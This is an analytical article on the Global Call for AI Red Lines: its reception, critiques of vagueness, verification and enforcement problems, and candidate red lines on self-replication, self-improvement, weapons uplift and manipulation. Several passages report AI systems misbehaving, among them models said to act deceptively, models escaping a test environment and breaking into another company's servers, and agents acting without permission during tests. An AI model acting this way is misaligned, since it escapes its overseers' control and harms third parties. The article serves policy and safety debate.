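# Reception, Criticism and Follow-up of the Global Call for AI Red Lines

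## What did the Global Call for AI Red Lines ask for, and how was it received?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter in which scientists, former heads of government and other public figures urge states to agree to international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. It was published on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its high-level week in New York, and its organisers have campaigned for it since.

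Three organisations were behind the launch. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit led by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, initiated the letter. The Future Society, a non-profit that advises American, European and other policymakers on AI, co-organised it through Niki Iliadis, its director of global AI governance. The third was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a research centre founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

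Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* reports that she did so while calling for efforts to "end Big Tech impunity through global accountability".

### The text and the examples

The eight-sentence letter warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen risks from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. It says that some systems have already behaved deceptively and that many experts expect human control to become harder to maintain. The signatories want an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" that builds on existing global frameworks and AI companies' voluntary commitments, and holds all developers of advanced AI to the same thresholds. They want the red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms"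 by the end of 2026.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not name any specific red lines. Those appear in the questions and answers on the campaign's website, where the organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A use red line limits what people may do with AI, for example by prohibiting governments from handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system. A behaviour red line limits what an AI system may do or be capable of, such as copying itself to other machines without human authorisation.

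As the World Economic Forum (2025) explained six months before the launch, the difference between forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours affects enforcement. Authorities would typically punish a forbidden use after the fact, as they do with other human conduct. They can also act before a forbidden behaviour occurs, by imposing requirements on how developers design the system. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025), published in Fast Company's South African edition, takes up the same idea and describes developers having to prove in advance, through testing and independent verification, that their systems will not cross the lines. The distinction is not always clear, though. The organisers class "cyber malicious use" as a behaviour, yet the ban they sketch applies to people who release attack software without controls.

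The organisers qualify these examples by saying that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line and that the answers may not capture every signatory's views. They have also kept editing the answers, which now refer to events in 2026. A person who signed in September 2025 therefore backed the idea of red lines and a deadline for them, but not any particular ban.

The letter calls for faster action than the organisers' own plan would deliver. The signatories ask for working, enforced rules by the end of 2026. The organisers set out their plan in the questions and answers, starting with the AI summit in India in February 2026 and the UN's new forum on AI governance in Geneva that July. The year would end with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them. A treaty with a list of prohibitions, auditable checks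 and an independent oversight body would come only after the deadline.

The letter deliberately leaves out the word "extinction". In the discussion under their LessWrong launch post, *Global call for AI red lines*, the organisers wrote that they had hesitated but decided against centring the message on extinction because most of the heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They focused instead on the loss of meaningful human control, which they saw as a precursor to most of the worst scenarios and a more concrete idea for policymakers. Some of the team had hoped to finish ten days after the French AI summit of February 2025, but agreeing on the text and collecting signatures took far longer.

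### Who signed, and who did not

The organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories at the launch, in their press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By mid-2026 they reported more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations, so roughly two-thirds of the individual signatures date from the first day.

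The early signatories included many people besides the researchers who usually sign letters about AI. Three were former heads of state or government: Mary Robinson of Ireland, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Enrico Letta of Italy. The ten Nobel laureates included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu. Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that polices the Chemical Weapons Convention, had experience with the kind of inspection regime the campaign wants. The former leaders could no longer commit their governments, but some serving legislators also signed. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, a Euronews report by Armangau (2025), highlighted two members of the European Parliament, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky.

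The Chinese signatories matter more than the celebrities because an agreement would need both the US and Chinese governments. They include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour); Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu; Xue Lan of Tsinghua University; and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* pointed out that many of the signatories, including senior Chinese scientists, had already signed a 2024 statement that, unlike the Global Call, specified red lines.

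Staff from American laboratories signed as individuals, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The campaign's list also includes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. None of the three companies appears among the signatory organisations, although the Chinese model developer Z.ai does. Creative Collaboration's *'AI red lines' campaign launches at U.N. Here's what they might be* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, wrongly lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signatory organisations.

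Transformer noted that the chief executives did not sign. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, a report for the trade site eWeek, contrasted this with their support for earlier appeals. Elon Musk had signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had backed a statement calling AI risk a global priority. In Jackson's view, the new letter differed because it demanded binding rules, which AI companies tend to resist while accepting voluntary ones. That explanation is consistent with what the three had supported before, but a missing signature is weak evidence of opposition, and Jackson quotes none of them on their reasons.

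### The press

Most of the first reports were straightforward. The Verge drew on a briefing where Segerie argued that countries unable to agree on what they want to do with AI should at least agree on "what AI must never do". Iliadis told the same reporters that companies' own safety policies fall short of real enforcement and that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth". Responding to the worry about innovation, Russell said AI companies could comply by not building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches human abilities in all areas) until they knew how to make it safe. He added that people could get better medical diagnosis without accepting the danger of AGI.

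The news agency AFP spread the story most widely. SpaceDaily published its dispatch as *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), and the same text ran on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and in The Jakarta Post, Malaysia's The Star, Hong Kong's The Standard and Bangladesh's The Financial Express. The dispatch simplified the proposal. It described red lines as bans on "uses", and every example it gave was something people might do with AI, from commanding nuclear arsenals to social scoring. It reported that experts feared losing control of AI, but not that the campaign had proposed limits on the systems themselves. Armangau's report also left out these limits. The Verge did mention self-replication, in its opening sentence.

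Segerie has put the total at 300 media mentions and has named AP, AFP, Le Monde, NBC, the BBC and the New York Times among the outlets. Such a total can include reprints. One AFP dispatch accounts for at least six mentions, and the Mashable piece and its repost would add two more. The count is decent evidence of reach, and the Asian newspapers confirm that the news travelled beyond Europe and North America. But the count doesn't show how many editors assigned a reporter to the story, how many people read it, or whether the coverage was friendly.

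Some of the coverage was sceptical. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* summed up the organisers' attitude to their own examples as "you can make your own rules". It doubted that the United States would join, since parts of the Trump administration were reportedly already annoyed at AI companies that would not let them use their tools for domestic surveillance. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) placed the letter in a long series of appeals that "increasingly feel like experts screaming into the void", and thought it unlikely that the United States or China would slow down to enact red lines. Transformer called the statement a meaningful step towards international consensus, but also expected little concrete governance to follow, largely because of American opposition.

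A Computerworld story, which the aggregator Briefly excerpted as *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, presented the proposed bans as a possible burden on companies that use AI.

### Endorsements and dismissals

Three days after the launch, the organisers presented the letter at AI Safety Connect, an event at UN headquarters. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said there that certain systems "should not be built or deployed" and described the Global Call as "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The setting was friendly, since two co-founders of The Future Society started the event series and Aguirre shared the red lines panel with Iliadis and Segerie.

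Industry representatives also spoke. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, described its work with member companies to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft called the event and the UN's planned dialogue on AI "young mechanisms" that need wider input. Communications of the ACM reported no position on the Global Call from either speaker, or from the Finnish, South Korean, Singaporean and Indian ministers and officials who opened the day by expressing general support for safe and trustworthy AI.

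Civil society groups, many of which work far from the AI laboratories, received the call more warmly. *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check 'Unprecedented Dangers'* reports that Edetaen Ojo signed both personally and for Media Rights Agenda, the Nigerian press freedom group he directs. The campaign's list also includes similar organisations from Bangladesh, Nepal and the Gambia. Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO, which helps non-profits use AI, defended the campaign in an interview with the civil society alliance CIVICUS, *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. Wang argued that enforceable limits keep technological progress safe and accountable, and that groups like AI4NGO can bring excluded voices into the policy debate. Much of the rest of the interview closely follows the campaign's own questions and answers, so it is better evidence of support than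 of independent assessment.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for arguing that current AI is much less capable than its makers suggest, signed with reservations. In *AI red lines*, he wrote that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" in the claim that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and that he had a different view of what present models are doing. He signed anyway, "because we have let too much slide". Hinton, who has spent years warning that systems surpassing humans are coming, also signed. The Mashable writer suspected that only a letter this unspecific could have got both men to sign.

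Some of the readers who replied to Marcus were unpersuaded. One could not see how someone who considers AI error-prone and limited could sign a petition for protection against it. Another rejected the letter's premise, arguing that the deception that worries its signatories is a pattern AI learns from human training, that mass unemployment is a myth, and that the real danger is people using AI for propaganda. A third worried more about shoddy AI, oversold by its vendors, getting entrenched in government and the military. These anonymous comments don't show how widespread such views are, but the readers questioned whether the letter addresses the right danger, which most of the journalists did not do.

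On LessWrong, where many readers take the possibility of human extinction from AI seriously, some critics thought the call did not go far enough. Commenters regretted that the letter left out extinction, and one thought the most important red line would be superintelligence itself, since narrower bans might not contain a system that far exceeded human abilities. The organisers replied that a red line on self-improvement would cover the precursors to superintelligence. The commenter then asked how such a line would work in practice, given that laboratories already use AI to write code and run evaluations. One of Marcus's readers asked more bluntly, "Where is the draft agreement?" and told him to write the lines down.

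## Is the call too vague, and could such an agreement be enforced?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pressed hardest for actual lines. In October 2025 he argued with Segerie in the comments on *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Segerie's page for short posts on the site. Segerie had reported that almost all members of the UN Security Council favoured regulating AI or setting red lines, and had quoted Secretary-General António Guterres on the need to ensure that AI "never lowers the barriers" to acquiring prohibited weapons.

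Habryka was glad overall that the campaign existed, but none of these lines seemed "very red" to him, meaning bright and clear. Current AI systems already give a little help to people trying to make biological weapons, so in his view AI developers have crossed Guterres's line. He asked whether Guterres therefore wanted to ban all AI development immediately.

Segerie answered, correctly, that the wording was Guterres's and not the campaign's. But the campaign's own examples include a ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", with no indication of how much help counts. Habryka replied that existing models arguably break that rule too.

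Segerie gave a fuller defence of leaving specific red lines out of the letter. He wrote that the exact wording of a red line is "finicky" and has to come out of a dedicated negotiation, and that naming one in the letter would probably have killed the project. Even the core team was unsure how to word the lines, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. But this also supports Habryka's case, because if the people who drafted the letter could not settle on a line, its 200 signatures are weak evidence that anyone else has.

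Habryka then criticised the campaign's definition of a red line as a prohibition on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit. He thought this described any law about AI, and that the letter amounted to a call to govern AI well by the end of 2026. He said a red line should have an identifiable trigger, after which governments take drastic action. To show that the campaign's examples lacked one, he wrote three deliberately bad red lines in the same style, banning AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population, that communicate inaccurate things or serve propaganda, or that take water from communities short of it.

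Segerie replied that the campaign wants an international agreement with hard prohibitions, not just a duty to run tests, and that the letter lists the risks the campaign has in mind. This distinguishes the Global Call from a state law or a reporting requirement. But a treaty could contain the three bad red lines as easily as the campaign's examples, and Segerie never said what would rule them out. He did offer some more precise candidate red lines, including OpenAI's internal rule to halt development if a model can fully automate AI research before adequate safeguards exist.

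Habryka ended up less confident that the project was good. He found it "quite sneaky" to campaign for red lines in general while favouring a narrow set of policies, and he expected conflict once signatories discovered they had backed different things. Segerie conceded that the letter could look vague "or even evasive" and that negotiations might be painful, but he thought the questions and answers made clear what people were signing. However, the organisers themselves warn that those answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

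### Does an arbitrary threshold help?

Segerie had a better answer on self-replication, where Habryka saw no natural threshold because models keep improving on the relevant tests. Segerie agreed that the boundary is blurred but argued that governments should pick one anyway. He wrote that nuclear and aviation safety have no natural threshold either. Regulators settled on a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year for a plane or a nuclear plant, but could have chosen a figure ten times higher or lower. A technical body could set the numbers for AI outside the treaty text and update them as the science changes.

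His aviation figure of 1 in 10,000 does not match the one CeSIA published the following month. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda* put the limit for a catastrophic aircraft system failure at about one in a billion flight hours. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is three in a million per year, roughly thirty times stricter than 1 in 10,000. The two numbers also measure different things, since the aviation limit applies separately to each type of failure, while 1 in 10,000 per year is a common nuclear benchmark for reactor core damage.

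The mix-up does not weaken the argument that a useful threshold can be arbitrary. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that signed the Global Call, compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. It found that government agencies in those industries commonly define how much risk is acceptable. But aviation engineers can use decades of failure records to work out whether a design meets the limit. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, and CeSIA itself calls the state of the art in AI risk modelling "bad" in its agenda. A limit of one in a billion is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model's risk is that low or as high as one in a hundred.

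### Three meanings of "red line"

Some of the dispute is about what "red line" means. Habryka uses the term for a trigger for drastic action. *Drawing the Line* (2026), which the human rights group Global Partners Digital published just before the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, uses it for a categorical ban where harms are inherent to a system's purpose and "no safeguard is sufficient". Examples include social scoring, predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance. Such a ban needs no capability threshold, because a government breaks it by deciding to run the system, regardless of how capable the software is. The group argues that existing human rights law already requires such limits.

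The World Economic Forum article of March 2025 instead proposes testing whether a red line is clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same across places and times. Stuart Russell and his co-authors admitted that some of their own examples fail this test. They singled out advice on weapons of mass destruction, since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and prior knowledge.

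Whether a red line is a categorical ban or a trigger for a pause affects what governments would be agreeing to, and a government might accept one kind and refuse the other. A categorical ban works well for social scoring but not for weapons uplift (the extra ability AI gives someone to make such weapons), because the biology that helps an attacker also helps vaccine researchers, so somebody has to decide how much help is too much. The campaign defines red lines categorically, using the words "under any circumstances". Yet in its questions and answers, it says companies have begun putting red lines into practice, and quotes OpenAI's promise to halt development of the most dangerous hacking models "until" it has specified safeguards, which is a trigger because development can resume afterwards.

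Lawyers have argued on both sides. Marc Rotenberg, who teaches privacy law at Georgetown and signed the letter, argued in an IEEE talk announced as *AI and the Global Call for Red Lines* (2025) that "well-defined red lines do help" by protecting rights and letting developers know where they stand. His evidence includes the EU AI Act, for which legislators did the drafting that the Global Call postpones. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) examines AI companies' own red lines on warfare, not the Global Call, and argues that these set "a remarkably low bar" by focusing on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. The campaign cites Anthropic's refusal to drop that kind of restriction from a Pentagon contract as a sign of progress. If Shoker and Dorsey are right, a clear red line can still permit most of the harmful conduct.

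### Leaving out extinction and superintelligence

Some LessWrong readers found the letter vague because it mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. One worried that leaving out superintelligence would make the subject seem less serious. The organisers say that a text about extinction would have put off most heads of state, and that early trials with potential signatories supported their choice. Outsiders cannot check the claim about heads of state, but it is plausible. Another reader defended the choice, arguing that talk of extinction invites people to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The letter does open with the prospect of AI that far surpasses human abilities, so the omission is partly a matter of wording.

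The broad wording has a drawback, though, which Habryka predicted and which appeared on a small scale in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers, Segerie wrote that recursive self-improvement "has always been a clear red line", and that this was why the signatories had urged governments to act. The letter does not mention self-improvement, and the campaign's website lists a ban on it only as an example. Marcus, who balked at the word "soon", seems very unlikely to give that as his reason for signing.

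### What AI researchers think of a line on automated research

The best evidence on researchers' opinions also concerns self-improvement. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI systems that take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they concern red lines in general and not the Global Call.

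Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they split over whether red lines are a good response. The sharpest divide by employer that Field and colleagues describe was over whether automation would lead to explosive growth in AI abilities, which academics doubted more than laboratory staff did. The named objections to red lines come mostly from current and former laboratory researchers, with some from non-profits, so they cannot be attributed to academics who think the danger is remote.

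A forecaster at a non-profit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the runaway process people fear. Suppose governments banned any model that scores above 80% on a test of AI research skills. Everyone could see when a model crossed the line, but a company might automate its research with several models that each score 70%. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would cover that case, but nobody could say when it began, since engineers already use software to improve software. Habryka's clear trigger therefore has a drawback that he and Segerie did not discuss in their exchange. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds a similar trade-off in the conditions for loosening a limit on AI. Conditions that are easier to verify tend to track the danger less accurately.

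The researchers also worried about timing. One said that red lines could block useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. CeSIA's agenda acknowledges the same problem, using the example of OpenAI, which hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. A ban on the next generation of models would have been reasonable on the evidence available then, but in hindsight it would probably have been a mistake.

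Field and colleagues conclude that researchers prefer transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how far a company has automated its research. That conclusion is stronger than their interviews support. Almost all participants liked transparency, but only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, and a government could adopt both. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the sample was not random, so the study's arguments are more useful than its headcounts.

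### The Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent

Vagueness and enforcement are connected. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the conditions that make arms control feasible, including clarity about the restraint countries want and their ability to verify each other's compliance. The number of countries that must join also matters.

One of the organisers' precedents weakens their case on enforcement. They cited the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, as proof that rivals could agree on binding limits at the height of the Cold War. A LessWrong reader objected that the convention had no verification and that the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons programme after signing. The reader was right. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the convention has no formal process for inspections and that it took defectors to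 expose the Soviet programme. Each member state still relies on its own resources to judge whether the others comply, according to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Segerie replied that the team knew this history, which was why the letter mentions verification and enforcement, and that he would see about adding a caveat. In mid-2026 the campaign's website still cited the convention without a caveat. The organisers had also added the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they say "went further" by creating a body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is a much better precedent for inspection, but AI models would be harder to inspect than chemical stockpiles, which inspectors can find and weigh, because a model is a file that its owner can copy.

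The objections to biological weapons inspections would also be raised against AI inspections. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, the United States has long maintained that verification would expose biotech companies' trade secrets without solving the problem, because biological activities are inherently impossible to verify. In September 2025, President Trump announced an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a tool could help members interpret information but could not create a verification regime they have never agreed to.

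### What could inspectors see?

To address cheating, the organisers propose an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new body would write standard auditing procedures and check AI systems from any company or country, while national governments would license developers and punish violations. The main technical question is how a company could prove compliance without giving away its secrets, which CeSIA's agenda still treats as open.

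Inspectors could see much of the hardware. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a computing threshold and let monitors follow it. Such a run needs thousands of advanced chips in buildings that use a lot of power. The agreement could also require operators to hand over usage logs, and chips might one day produce cryptographic proof of how their owners used them. In this respect AI is easier to monitor than biology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

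However, counting chips would only show that someone was training a large model. To find out whether the model could help build a weapon or copy itself to other machines, inspectors would have to test it, including versions that the company keeps for internal use. Verifying a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI would require access to military command systems, which no nuclear power is likely to grant. Computation is also an imperfect measure of a model's abilities. As Daley notes, better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of chips, and models can gain new abilities without a new training run by computing for longer when they answer.

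Even the hardware checks would reveal sensitive information. An inspector who learns how a cluster's chips are connected and how heavily they are used also learns how fast a rival can mobilise computing power, and perhaps which sites do military work. If states restrict access for that reason, their rivals are less sure that they aren't cheating and demand more access. Daley compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley suggests designing the monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, but calls it conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

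*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts held American companies to the rules. It calls meaningful verification "almost impossible", because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". (Dodge and Hochberg say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) This is a good argument against red lines on use, since nothing physical changes when someone uses a model for a forbidden purpose, but it is much weaker against limits on training. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing hours and electricity are not open to inspections or ceilings, but a data centre is easier to find than a laboratory flask. Their prediction that China would cheat supports strict verification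 as much as it supports rejecting a treaty.

Enforcement also requires a way to respond to breaches once they are detected. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the IAEA. Finke, who has also led a project for CeSIA, assumes that without technical means of halting each other's AI development, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. CeSIA's agenda lists possible responses to a breach, from taxes to far more severe measures, but leaves the choice to future research. On LessWrong, the policy researcher David Manheim argued that red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and that drawing unenforceable ones makes violations inevitable.

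Monitoring also has to be fast, because discovering a forbidden model after its owner has trained and copied it would be too late. Daley proposes that scientists and companies start testing monitoring methods before governments settle their treaty positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent. That group spent two decades developing the methods later used to verify the nuclear test ban, while the Global Call gave governments fifteen months to reach an agreement.

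## Which specific red lines have been proposed since, and can they be defined?

The organisers published eight examples of red lines when they launched the letter. Four barred people from giving AI control of nuclear weapons, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, and passing an AI system off as a human. The other four concerned the release of attack software, help with weapons of mass destruction, AI self-replication, and systems that people could not shut down if they lost control of them. By mid-2026 the Global Call for AI Red Lines website listed ten examples.

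One new proposal to protect children would ban AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material and from interacting with minors in hidden or manipulative ways. It would also require companies to assess a product's effects on children's rights before release and to monitor the product afterwards. These two duties are ordinary regulation rather than red lines in the campaign's sense, because a company that carries them out may still offer the product.

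The other addition is a ban on deploying systems that are used to manipulate large populations and whose powers of persuasion "demonstrably exceed human expert levels". Researchers could test for such powers by having a model and professional campaigners argue the same case to different groups. But the ban would not cover a system that only matched the professionals, even if it held a million conversations at once.

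The organisers also lengthened their example on cyber misuse. At launch it covered the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. It now lists three cases: AI that lets novices trick people into giving up their passwords in mass attacks, AI that carries out attacks on well-defended infrastructure from start to finish, and AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This gives evaluators something to test, but the third case depends on the defenders as well as the model. If software companies learned to fix flaws faster, the same model could go from forbidden to permitted.

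### Self-replication

The line on self-replication goes back to March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met for two days in Beijing. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. The meeting, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the statement, an AI system must not be "able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The scientists also drew lines on weapons, cyberattacks, power-seeking and deceiving designers or regulators. The campaign's examples include the first two but not the last two.

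Read literally, the Beijing wording covers software that worries nobody, such as AI agents that start extra copies of themselves to split up a large task without human assistance each time. The word "able" is also a problem. Copying a file takes one command, so a weak model can copy itself if it has access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while a much stronger model without that access may not be able to.

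The campaign's version partly deals with this. It drops "assistance" and requires only "explicit human authorization", so a company could approve the extra copies in advance. It also limits the ban on self-improvement to systems that improve themselves "significantly". But the organisers don't say whether one general approval, given when a customer installs the software, would count as explicit.

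A better test is whether a model can complete every step of replication while people try to stop it. It would have to obtain its weights, find or pay for a computer, start the copy there and keep it running. Evaluators already score models on steps like these, and the scores have been rising. Any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, but Segerie says governments should pick one anyway. The Beijing scientists wanted to put the burden on developers to show, through evaluations or even mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the line.

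The question is becoming less hypothetical. The campaign cites a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation in which experts thought AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) recounts incidents from mid-2026 in which AI agents acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute alone recorded nineteen such incidents in ten test runs. Breaking into someone else's computer is one of the steps in self-replication, though such actions are not self-replication themselves.

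### Weapons uplift

The scientists in Beijing wrote that AI should not "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. The campaign's example drops "substantially" and refers to systems that "facilitate" the development of such weapons. This makes it harder to answer Habryka's objection that deployed models already cross the line. The campaign's own website cites 2025 assessments in which leading companies rate their newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium to high.

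Participants in a later workshop at the Athens Roundtable, a conference series that met in London in December 2025, discussed an even broader line. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the results. The line would stop AI systems from producing any formula, molecular structure or protein sequence that somebody could use to make a chemical or biological weapon, but many drug and vaccine researchers need that kind of output.

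Uplift studies could supply a narrower definition. Researchers give the same task to people working alone, to people working with AI and to AI by itself, then compare the results. Governments could forbid any model that raises novices' success rate on certain laboratory tasks by more than a fixed amount. The Athens participants suggested using uplift studies to measure manipulation, but the method seems better suited to weapons, where a task more clearly succeeds or fails. Only two of the 101 laws, guidelines and other official documents that Schwab and colleagues examined mention such studies: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the UK institute's description of its evaluations.

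Even a good uplift study would not show how much more likely an attack had become. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on how to calculate this. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the odds of each, but nobody can list everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. The paper compares two proposed methods. One estimates the likelihood and harm of particular scenarios, while the other uses a Bayesian network, in which the chance of each step depends on the steps before it. Unsolved problems still prevent the use of either method on a large scale.

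Instead of negotiating a new weapons line, several Athens participants proposed using court cases to extend the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty to AI, partly because a new treaty might be weaker. This approach has the advantage of relying on prohibitions most states have already accepted, but the treaties don't set a threshold for how much help an AI model may give. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits many toxic chemicals for medical or industrial purposes, so whether a chemical is allowed depends on its intended use, which a model's developer often cannot know. A court could rule that states must not use AI to build chemical weapons without deciding how much chemistry a chatbot may teach its users.

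According to the campaign, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees that convention, used a March 2026 report to begin listing the ways people might misuse AI in connection with chemical weapons. The campaign thinks such technical work could form the basis of red lines. Evaluators can use a list like this to choose which tasks to test, but governments would still have to decide how well a model should be allowed to perform on them.

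### Recursive self-improvement

Companies have already set some numerical thresholds for recursive self-improvement. In its November 2025 research agenda, CeSIA proposed merging OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds so that campaigners could say the major laboratories already supported a shared minimum. It also complained that companies' own red lines were often weak or vague, which lets a company reinterpret them to allow its next model.

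A model crosses OpenAI's threshold if it performs as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace would have to be sustainable for several months. Crossing the threshold triggers the halt in development that Segerie had cited to Habryka.

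Anthropic's threshold uses effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute for the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. A model crosses the threshold if it can produce two years of such growth in one year. Two years of growth is a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounds to 1,000, equivalent to about 1.94 years of growth.

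Merging the two would be hard. Roughly speaking, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress, while OpenAI's second test requires a fivefold increase. If OpenAI's test were applied to Anthropic's measure, effective compute would have to grow by a factor of 35^5, or about 52 million, in a year. The baselines also differ, since OpenAI compares progress with 2024 and Anthropic with the six years before it.

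Both numbers also measure the results of research, not who did it. A company could achieve a 1,000-fold increase by buying many more chips while humans still did the research. AI could also take over the research during a chip shortage without speeding up progress much. The results may also arrive too late to be useful, although Anthropic counts projected growth as well. OpenAI's test of a superhuman research scientist could give an earlier warning, but it doesn't include a number. CeSIA could reply that imperfect numbers that companies have already accepted are better than none. The Athens participants took a similar view and wanted regulators to begin by measuring whether companies keep to their own limits.

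But companies can change these limits. Anthropic replaced the policy that CeSIA quoted with a new version in February 2026, and OpenAI announced that August that it would rewrite its safety rules. CeSIA's quotations no longer reliably show what either company would do. Governments that wanted a lasting threshold would have to write the numbers into their own rules.

### The workshops

The Athens session brought together 76 people from 16 countries. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and included representatives of the OECD, UNESCO and national AI safety institutes. They worked in small groups in private, and The Future Society later analysed anonymised transcripts. It sorted the results into seven domains and warned that the lines had "notable support" but not "full consensus". It published no vote counts, so it is unclear how many participants supported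 each line.

| Domain | A line that participants discussed | An obstacle or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and children's safety | No public release of systems that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a large scale | Proving that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm |
| Loss of control | No models that update their own weights while running | AI already helps to improve AI, so any limit looks arbitrary |
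| CBRN weapons | No answers that could help someone make such weapons | Rivalry between major powers, and the military value of the weapons |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No deployment of models that can communicate through hidden signals | Ordinary monitoring rarely detects such signals |
| Critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions but not carry them out without a person | Governments fear the cost of adopting AI slowly |
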